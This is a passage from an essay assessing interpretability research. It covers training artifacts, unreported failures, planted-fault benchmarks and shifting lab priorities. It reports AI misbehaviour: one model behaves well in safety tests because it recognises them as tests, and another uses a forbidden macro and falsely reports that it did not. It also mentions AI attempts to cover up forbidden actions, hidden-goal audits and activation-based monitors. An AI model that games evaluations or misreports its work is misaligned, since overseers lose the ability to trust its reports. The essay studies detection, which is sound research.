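In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the broad definition and cites three of the successes: register tokens, outlier values and attention sinks. Potts concedes that such analyses can be informal and less structured than most interpretability research, but still counts them as interpretability. That seems fair for registers and attention sinks, where the people who studied the models' internals also designed the fix. It would be less convincing for attention gates, given how the Qwen team chose them.

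In an appendix to the same 2025 post, Google DeepMind's team extends its scope beyond using internals to gain understanding. The wider scope covers anything that involves either internals or understanding, including reading a model's written reasoning. It makes sense for choosing research projects, but it can't be used to measure the value of examining internals, because it also covers work that doesn't examine them.

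### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Usage statistics later showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of the word, about 78 times the rate in other responses.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with creature words. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI found many more examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI instructed its coding version to avoid mentioning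 the creatures.

OpenAI doesn't mention inspecting weights or activations. The symptom was a word whose uses anyone could count, and the company had the rewards and the data. OpenAI does say what it changed, but it doesn't report a training run that differed only in the reward, so the cause is no better tested than that of Claude's foreign-language replies.

### Missing failures

The thirteen cases are known because someone found a cause, or at least a promising candidate, and published it, so they are not a random sample. If ten teams search for the origin of an anomaly and one succeeds, readers will probably hear of one success and no failures. The table therefore can't show how often looking inside a model works.

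Google DeepMind's team is an exception, since it published its disappointing results with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 on them and expected classifiers built on their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still found SAEs useful for discovering things it had not thought to look for. It says it would have struggled to judge SAEs confidently by measuring only how well they reconstruct activations, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

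Ordinary debugging is underreported too. Companies rarely explain the faults they fix. OpenAI, for example, didn't explain what it changed in ChatGPT after the SolidGoldMagikarp posts. A fair comparison of interpretability and ordinary debugging would need their success rates on similar problems, including the searches that found nothing.

One way to get such rates is to plant a fault and count how often researchers find it. In an interview with Filan (2023), Casper discusses a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, hidden behaviours deliberately put into a network. Anthropic similarly tested its automated auditor on the deliberately altered Claude Haiku 3.5.

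Planted faults can be too easy to find by other means. Google DeepMind's team makes this point about an earlier exercise in which researchers looked for a model's hidden goal. The dataset given to the researchers contained some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

### What supporters and critics cite

Cases like these hardly appear in the best-known arguments about interpretability's value, apart from Potts's. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists 19 ways the field might reduce the risks from advanced AI. Its only empirical example is the sudden formation of induction heads, which illustrates how abilities can appear abruptly during training. Yet the first item on the list, finding out why a model gives bad answers, is close to what most of the teams in the table did. A small discussion group rated that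 item the most promising of the 19.

By 2025 the Google DeepMind team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It announced the change in a post with Nanda as first author, and asked researchers to test their insights on concrete tasks, much as the criteria above require. The post's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that behaved perfectly in safety tests partly because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 percent. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

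None of the training artifacts appears among the successes that Google DeepMind lists. The team is also wary of research on very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because their quirks may not carry over to current models. The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens count against a strict version of that view, since they were found in GPT-2 and GPT-J and the same strings then made GPT-3 malfunction. They also support a commenter on the post who objected that a focus on planned impact discourages discoveries driven by curiosity, because Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens while looking for something else.

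Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, as in the artifact cases, but Lindsey's examples are more serious and include cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another reason for the shift is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes the simple method that worked on Gemini's shutdown test less dependable.

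In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Casper argues that a large gap separates interpretability research from engineering, and asks why the tools don't help more with real problems if the aim is to make powerful systems safe. Casper has fairly simple debugging in mind, so the standard is not especially high. Registers and StreamingLLM meet it, but they came mostly from basic measurements, so much of the criticism of the specialized tools still stands.

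Another critic, evidently Dan Hendrycks, commented under Google DeepMind's post that the disappointment was foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research priorities, for this reason. The comment is about mechanistic interpretability and doesn't mention training artifacts. The narrow count partly supports it, although work that hasn't yet produced a confirmed repair may still do so.

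### From tokenizers to dangerous goals

Much of the interest in interpretability comes from the hope of detecting a model that pursues harmful aims while appearing to behave well. Repairing a tokenizer gives little evidence about whether this is possible. Under-trained tokens and massive activations are unusually easy targets, because their numerical values stand out and researchers can check a suspicion against the training data or the loss. Nobody knows of a comparable sign for a dangerous goal, which might involve many weights and affect the model's behaviour only in rare situations.

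It is also hard to know what a search for goals has missed. Land and Bartolo could check their ranking of under-trained tokens by prompting OLMo with nearly its whole vocabulary, but there is no comparable list of a model's goals or beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem when they used descriptions of activations to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They could only check that the measure changed as expected, such as by falling when they made the tests more realistic. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work.

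Questions about a single action are easier to answer. Anthropic's researchers examined a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a program despite being told not to, then added a variable stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team recommends investigating particular cases in this way to learn whether a model was scheming or merely confused, but it doesn't expect interpretability to prove that a model has no bad intentions.

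The artifact cases give some support to this more limited aim, because most also began with a specific anomaly and a few competing explanations. Tests with planted behaviours give more direct evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that individual neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey writes that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.
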